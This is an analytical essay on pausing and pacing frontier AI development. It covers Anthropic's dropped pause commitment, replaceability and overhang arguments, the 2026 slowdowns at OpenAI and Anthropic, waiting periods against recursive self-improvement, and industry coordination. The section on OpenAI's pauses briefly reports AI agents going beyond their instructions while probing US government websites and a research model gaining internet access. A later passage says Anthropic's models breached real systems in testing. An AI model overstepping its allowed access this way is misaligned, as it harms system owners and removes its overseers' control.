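Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had more practical reasons. The old policy would soon have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by governments. He saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that found that meeting the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgment. Admitting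 that a model had passed a threshold would have badly hurt the company, so people had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He also expected that pausing alone would convince hardly anyone, make Anthropic look alarmist, and make it easier for its rivals to recruit and raise money.

The argument is weaker than it first appears. When a leader stops, the fastest remaining company sets the pace, and it may not be the least careful. Anthropic's claim that the least careful would set the pace holds only if precautions slow companies so much that the careful ones generally fall behind, or if the others drop their precautions to keep up. A company that pauses training can also still study its existing models. Its research would become outdated gradually, so a three-month pause would hurt it far less than the multi-year pause Karnofsky feared.

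Some critics also objected that a careful company can stop being careful. If it keeps up with a careless rival by taking the same risks, it is no longer the careful company the argument was meant to keep in the race. Anthropic can answer that it gave up only the promise of stronger future safeguards and kept its existing ones, as GovAI confirms. But that answer becomes less convincing as models get more dangerous, because safeguards adequate for one generation may not be adequate for the next.

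Anthropic's case for dropping the promise is a replaceability argument: if it paused alone, rivals could take the lead and be less careful with it. The argument doesn't depend on a compute overhang, because rivals could do this even if no spare chips existed.

If a pause did slow the field, an overhang would be another reason to worry, because capabilities might jump when the pause ended. Someone who uses both arguments can therefore object to a pause whatever the value of *r*, because the pause achieves almost nothing when *r* is near 1 and may build up an overhang when *r* is near 0.

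The objections aren't equally strong, however. A pause that slows the field gains time, and AI Impacts expects only part of the lost progress to return in a jump. Whether the pause is worthwhile then depends on how useful the extra time is and how dangerous the jump is. But if the replaceability argument is right, the pause gains little time.

### Too replaceable to pause, influential enough to stay

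Anthropic believes that AI would advance almost as fast without it, and that its presence makes AI considerably safer. Both can be true if Anthropic, like MacAskill's engineer at the petrochemical company, has little effect on the overall pace but a real effect on how the work is done.

If an independent rival is two months behind, as in the earlier example, a year-long pause by Anthropic would delay the frontier by only two months. If Anthropic kept going, it could use that year to publish safety methods, admit outside evaluators and campaign for laws that bind all AI companies. Continuing might do more good than pausing, depending on how much those activities achieve and how much of that work Anthropic could still do while paused.

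This reading needs evidence that rivals would keep going at nearly full speed. Anthropic's rapid takeover of Colossus 1 suggests they might, since it shows how quickly one developer can use compute that another gives up. But a company that pauses training could keep its chips and use them to serve customers and do safety research, as the 2023 policy allowed. Rivals would then gain customers, investors and staff from the pause more readily than they would gain compute.

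It also needs evidence that rivals adopt safeguards they would otherwise have rejected or adopted much later. The spread of safety frameworks and Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators are the best examples, though other pressures contributed to both.

Finally, Anthropic's influence would have to depend on staying in the race, and the evidence for this is the weakest. Its most widely copied policy spread while its models were behind OpenAI's, and Amodei accepts that a company can raise standards without leading. Rivals could also imitate a pause. GovAI thought one would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted others to tackle the collective problem. If Anthropic can change its rivals' behavior, it can't simply assume they would ignore a pause.

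A defender can reply that rivals copy precautions that cost little. Publishing a policy is cheap, while stopping costs billions of dollars and might end the company. That makes the position consistent, but it also limits how much credit Anthropic can take, because the most important precautions may be expensive. Anthropic also cannot claim to have no effect on the speed of AI development. Amodei has admitted that being ahead accelerates the field, so giving up the lead should slow it at least a little.

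Settling the matter would require knowing whether, when a leader holds back, its rivals slow down, carry on as before, or speed up to take its place. In February 2026, Anthropic made a prediction about how rivals would respond and chose its policy before anyone had tested that prediction.

### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, viewed the new policy negatively at first but more favorably as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They had also never thought the company was likely to pause.

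They were still seriously concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report in which it admits those risks and defends the release would cause less alarm than a pause. They added that if the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. It could also have made some easy promises of its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

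Under the new arrangement, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. One goal was to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system. A nonbinding goal can therefore lead to useful work. But this one didn't require Anthropic to give up a release or fall behind a competitor, so it is poor evidence of what the company would do if safety required a large sacrifice.

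Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change in advance rather than quietly ignoring the policy later, but he thought the company had still broken promises that people relied on when deciding whether to support it. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. When a critic complained, before the change, that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had only said what the conditions were, and had never said that they wouldn't change.

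Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies. He had wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to give legislators something to copy. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had been consistent. METR's original proposal had included an exception for cautious companies whose rivals rushed ahead. But Anthropic's first policy contained only the much narrower emergency exception, so its readers had good reason to think the company had promised more than the proposal required.

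Other Anthropic employees conceded more. Drake Thomas preferred the new policy but said the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He counted himself among those who had shown poor judgment. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable. This is reasonable, because even a mistaken promise can persuade people to do things they can't undo. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of the promise. Other people may have campaigned less for binding laws because voluntary policies seemed to be working.

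The change also makes future agreements harder, since a promise to pause can reassure rivals only if they believe it. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic should now say it "intends" to do things, not that it is committed to them. He doubted that it would ever pause for long if doing so would seriously hurt the company, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it did. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) still thought, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company could be the best available option and yet not good enough.

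### When every company can point to its rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival developed or released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

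Each of these clauses is sensible for one company, but together they can lower everyone's standards. Suppose four companies have strong safeguards on models that could help terrorists. If one company drops its safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe rises from almost zero to 10%. Terrorists now have a model they can use, so each additional company that drops its safeguards adds only one percentage point. The second, third and fourth companies can each truthfully say that they are adding very little risk. The chance of a catastrophe ends up at 13%, and no company can lower it much alone, because restoring one set of safeguards reduces it by just one point.

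Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each company would be responsible for a quarter of the total risk, or 3.25 points, even though three of them could claim to have added only one point. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps somewhat, but the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower their standards. A clause like Anthropic's in 2024, which applies when a rival is merely about to cross a threshold, could also lead two companies to lower their safeguards because each expects the other to do so.

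GovAI also points out that the two versions of Anthropic's policy have different starting points. The second version started with strong safeguards for future models and allowed the company to lower them if others fell short. The third starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If two evenly matched companies both followed the old policy, they would begin with strong safeguards and neither would give the other a reason to weaken them. Under the new policy, each could wait for evidence that the other has strong safeguards. Both might then stay at the lower level, even if they would prefer the higher one, unless one of them strengthened its safeguards first without being obliged to.

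Karnofsky answers that companies know too little about one another's safeguards to make stricter commitments. If Anthropic had promised to pause unless it could prove that a rival was careless, it might have to make a large sacrifice by stopping when nobody thought stopping was useful. He regards the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions. He expects that if Anthropic found a way to make catastrophe from misaligned AI very unlikely, it would publish the evidence or show it privately to its competitors, who could then do the same. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to help each judge the other's evidence.

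## The 2026 slowdowns: what happens when one developer holds back

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it predicted that rivals would keep going if it paused. Later that year, both leading developers held back some of their work. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice. Anthropic postponed its next large training run and promised to wait two weeks before letting a new model help build its successor.

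### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

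OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work during the two-week pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It spent the two weeks attacking its own research environments to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. It wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that burden is ongoing, because the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks.

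OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters he felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He seems to have assumed other companies would soon build similar models whatever OpenAI did.

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Condon (2026) reported the halt on September 26 in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. The company said it would resume only when confident in its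 additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

Days later, OpenAI also canceled the release of a model over safety concerns. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the canceled release set the company back weeks to months.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to start pretraining its next model in November, would wait at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

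Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to projects such as alignment. Customers could still use every current Claude model.

The second measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training each model that "advances the frontier", before it uses that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Unlike postponing a single training run, the waiting period would apply to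 every new frontier model for as long as Anthropic keeps the rule.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that if Amodei were lying so publicly, an employee would probably expose him. Moving 100 researchers to other work is also harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

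### What rivals did meanwhile

The other leading companies said they agreed with Anthropic. On September 12, four of the industry's most powerful executives endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that it wasn't clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant, and that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

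Google DeepMind then released four models in seven weeks. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The first therefore came out at about the time OpenAI's second pause ended. One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' overall index in late October, when only selected users had access.

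Google probably wasn't reacting to OpenAI, even though this looks like a rival taking the place of a company that held back. A large model takes months to train and test, so Google must have started work on most of these well before September 20. Their release dates mainly reflect decisions from the spring and summer.

Rivals also had little time to respond. OpenAI disclosed most of its August pause afterward, and its September pause was almost half over when the public heard of it. Anthropic announced its delay weeks after the training run was due to begin.

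Even with more notice, the pauses would have been too short to show how replaceable either company is. Whether rivals depend on the leader matters only once they have caught up, and if a company with a two-month lead pauses for six weeks, its rivals will still be behind when it resumes. These pauses were also partial, so they should have delayed the frontier by less than their full length.

Neither company is known to have given up its chips, so the slowdowns don't show how quickly competitors would have taken them over. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is still better evidence of that.

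Axios reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during testing. If Anthropic became more careful that fall, it may have been responding to the danger that led OpenAI to pause, rather than to OpenAI's restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, Anthropic could delay its run without falling behind its closest competitor.

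In a better test, a leading developer would announce a pause in capabilities research longer than its lead over rivals, and someone would compare the rivals' training schedules before and after the announcement. Evaluators with access to several companies might be able to make that comparison.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has estimated how much Anthropic's two measures would slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

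The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts training, experiments and running AI systems that help with research as uses of capabilities compute. A company that postpones one pretraining run can still run experiments and use AI systems for research, and it can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. On these figures, dangerous AI arrives later by only about 5–7% of the six weeks.

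Amodei called the same six weeks very substantial, but he was comparing them with the gaps between companies. If Lifland is right, the delay also shortens Anthropic's lead by only a few days. The delay may still be worthwhile, because it gives the company six more weeks to protect its weights before it has a more powerful model for someone to steal.

Lifland expects more from the waiting period, as long as Anthropic keeps it throughout takeoff. He gives medians for two milestones:

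| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

The second milestone moves further than the first because the effect accumulates once AI does much of the research. A simple equation, much cruder than the group's model, shows how. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the AI doing it. Without a wait, ability grows exponentially at some rate *k*. With a wait of length *L*, developers always use the model they had *L* earlier, and ability grows at a lower rate λ, where

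λ = *k*e^(−λ*L*)

If ability would otherwise double every three months, a 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 3.3 months, and a 75-day wait lengthens it to about 4.4 months. If ability would otherwise double every month, the 14-day wait adds more than a quarter to the doubling time. A waiting period therefore has the largest effect when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, partly because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to a rule that would have little effect if they are right.

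The 60–90 day estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies might improve their models in steps small enough to escape the rule. Lifland also warns that all these medians come from wide distributions and are highly uncertain.

The group calls Anthropic's steps small, but it wants much stronger measures. It would like to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. In August it suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year, though they call the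 estimate rough. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, so elifland and romeo (2026) suggest combining them if politics allows, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*.

By the median estimates, a company with a two-month lead could keep the 14-day wait on its own through both milestones and still be first. If it adopted the 60–90 day wait alone, it would lose its lead before the second milestone.

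### Does holding back store up a jump?

The usual overhang objection to a pause is that progress will rebound afterward. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2023) disputes this objection but illustrates it with a simple scale. In its example, AI normally gains one point of capability per period and becomes dangerous at ten points. If developers stop at zero and then gain ten points in the last period, researchers get almost no time with models at seven, eight or nine points.

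This argument assumes that nearly all the missed progress returns at once, and that researchers learn the most useful things from models just short of dangerous. The essay grants the second assumption for the sake of argument and disputes the first. During a pause, investors have less reason to fund hardware research, new chip factories or AI startups. Fewer people enter the field, and nobody builds the software needed for much larger training runs. A developer can't make up all this missed work at once when the pause ends, because many of the steps have to happen in order. The essay cites the hardware shortage of 2023 as evidence that companies couldn't suddenly scale up even if they wanted to.

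It also argues that safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang quickly. If the last stretch before superintelligence would take about two years without a pause, developers would have to catch up within months, or perhaps a year. If catching up also took two years, researchers would have just as long to work with advanced models and would have gained the length of the pause.

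*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports part of this reply. It presents a model, with limited experimental evidence, in which slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms. If the model is right, algorithms would improve more slowly during a worldwide pause in large experiments.

Some people oppose a pause because they expect a lasting slowdown rather than a rebound. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. That might alarm someone who wants superintelligence soon, but if wolajacy is right, a pause would add very little to any later jump in capabilities.

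Both the rebound argument and the reply are mainly about stopping the whole field. When one company holds back, Nvidia still has other customers and investors can fund competitors, so worldwide investment and hardware research fall by much less than they would in a general pause. The company's rivals also keep developing, so the field doesn't stand still and then jump. Any overhang that builds up is mostly in the company's own ability to scale.

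That amount is small for a six-week delay. If Anthropic's compute quadruples in a year, it grows by about 17% in six weeks, so its January run could be about 17% larger than the one it planned for November. Better algorithms would add to that gain. A year's delay at the same growth rate would allow a run four times as large.

Anthropic uses its chips for other work in the meantime, but it can move them back to pretraining in January. If it spends the six weeks on experiments that make pretraining more efficient, the later run could make up for much of the delay.

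AI Impacts points out that the same uncertainty determines how much of its lead a company loses by pausing. If the company quickly catches up to where it would have been, it loses little ground to its rivals, but its capabilities jump. If it resumes at its old rate, there is no jump, but it stays behind by the length of the pause. A critic of pausing therefore can't count both the full jump and the full loss of lead, because each week of progress the company regains in a rebound also restores a week of its lead.

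What a company does with its compute during a slowdown also matters for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when capabilities arrive, while moving it from capabilities research delays them and gives safety research more time. In one version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research. This suggests that a company could do a lot for safety without slowing down, though the result depends on how much safety research the model assumes each chip can produce.

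OpenAI's extra monitoring slows research without creating a backlog, as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring in place. If a run needs 20% more compute for monitoring this year, it will need the extra compute next year too. A 14-day waiting period works similarly, because developers can use each model for research once the wait ends. But if a government suddenly abolished a 90-day wait, every company could start doing research with models three months more advanced on the same day.

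*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns against pausing before the period when extra time is most useful, because a pause that ends too early might leave researchers with no more time in that period, or even less. Since nobody knows exactly when that period will come, the essay favors limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on compute that rises at an adjustable rate. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise calls it a "blunder" to halt and then resume from a worse position, but is open to adjusting the speed of development.

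### Are calls to slow down good for business?

The endorsements aroused suspicion because four rival executives rarely agree to something that would cost them all money. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for example by writing rules that keep out newcomers.

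A leading company stands to gain from limits on everyone, because they would make it harder for others to overtake it and might spare it part of the cost of competing. Berkowitz also notes that the industry was facing angry voters and proposals to ban the most advanced AI, and that supporting a slower pace may have been its only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is worried but doesn't trust Anthropic to act on that worry. He points out that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the company's stock market listing. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

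*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic went ahead with the listing on November 19 and raised $81 billion, more than any company before it. The company announced the training delay 11 days later, after it had the investors' money. It now has shareholders who may object to longer delays.

But slowing down also has commercial costs. AI stocks fell in the days after the September endorsements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying without a law requiring it to, but six weeks and a two-week wait are small concessions for a company of its size.

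Parrack makes a different case that slowing down can be in a company's own interest. A developer that rushes may lose more time to failed runs and emergency pauses than it gains, so careful development might be just as fast overall. This is a good reason for a company to develop carefully, but it also means that some of what companies call slowing down may not delay powerful AI.

A limit that binds every leading developer could reduce risk even if some executives supported it for selfish reasons. It should still have outside enforcement, because companies that support a rule for commercial reasons may abandon it when it becomes expensive.

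### Slowing down together

The Council on Foreign Relations describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If all the leading developers slow down together, none can fill the gap another leaves. The excuse that someone else would scale anyway then applies only to developers outside the agreement.

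A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave rough numbers for whether a careful company should stop. Suppose things go well with 80% probability if that company builds powerful AI quickly, but with only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome to 60%, while a joint slowdown would raise it to 95%. On these numbers, stopping for good makes sense only if rivals are at least 57% likely to follow. But if the company can resume when nobody follows, and a short pause lowers its chance of a good outcome by only two percentage points, pausing makes sense if rivals are at least 12% likely to follow.

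*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends this kind of reversible pause. A leading company would stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the researchers to alignment and products, and resume if others didn't pause too. The post replies to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander thinks careful companies that stop alone may throw away a lead they will need later. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants them to wait until they have nearly superintelligent models, then pause together and "burn the lead" on alignment research with the models' help.

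Irving admits that his plan would require the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies seldom base large decisions on such evidence. For example, outsiders can't tell from Google's four releases whether it sped up, slowed down or kept to an old schedule.

Larsen and Dean's proposal would provide better evidence. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the share of compute that each used. An independent auditor would check the figures. Rivals could then confirm that a company claiming to slow down had moved compute out of capabilities research. Sorting the jobs would probably be the hardest part, because much safety research also makes models more capable.

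An agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese developers. In September, Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at roughly 4–8 months but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because they learn so much from American models. During that year, they would advance at only a third to two-thirds of the American frontier's pace before the halt.

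Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could cut its research speed by almost half and still keep pace. Lifland replies, in effect, that keeping pace isn't enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement.

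Governments haven't offered one. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. Carlsmith thinks frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain could help governments enforce limits. He is still fairly pessimistic, even about regulation within one country.

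A coordinated slowdown would also make the overhang problem more serious, because chips may pile up if everyone holds back for years. When only one company holds back, its rivals use much of the opportunity. The AI Futures Project compares compute that an agreement keeps out of capabilities research to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It therefore proposed that an international agreement include a way for each side to destroy the other's compute in that case. Slower chip production and a cap that rises gradually would be less drastic precautions.
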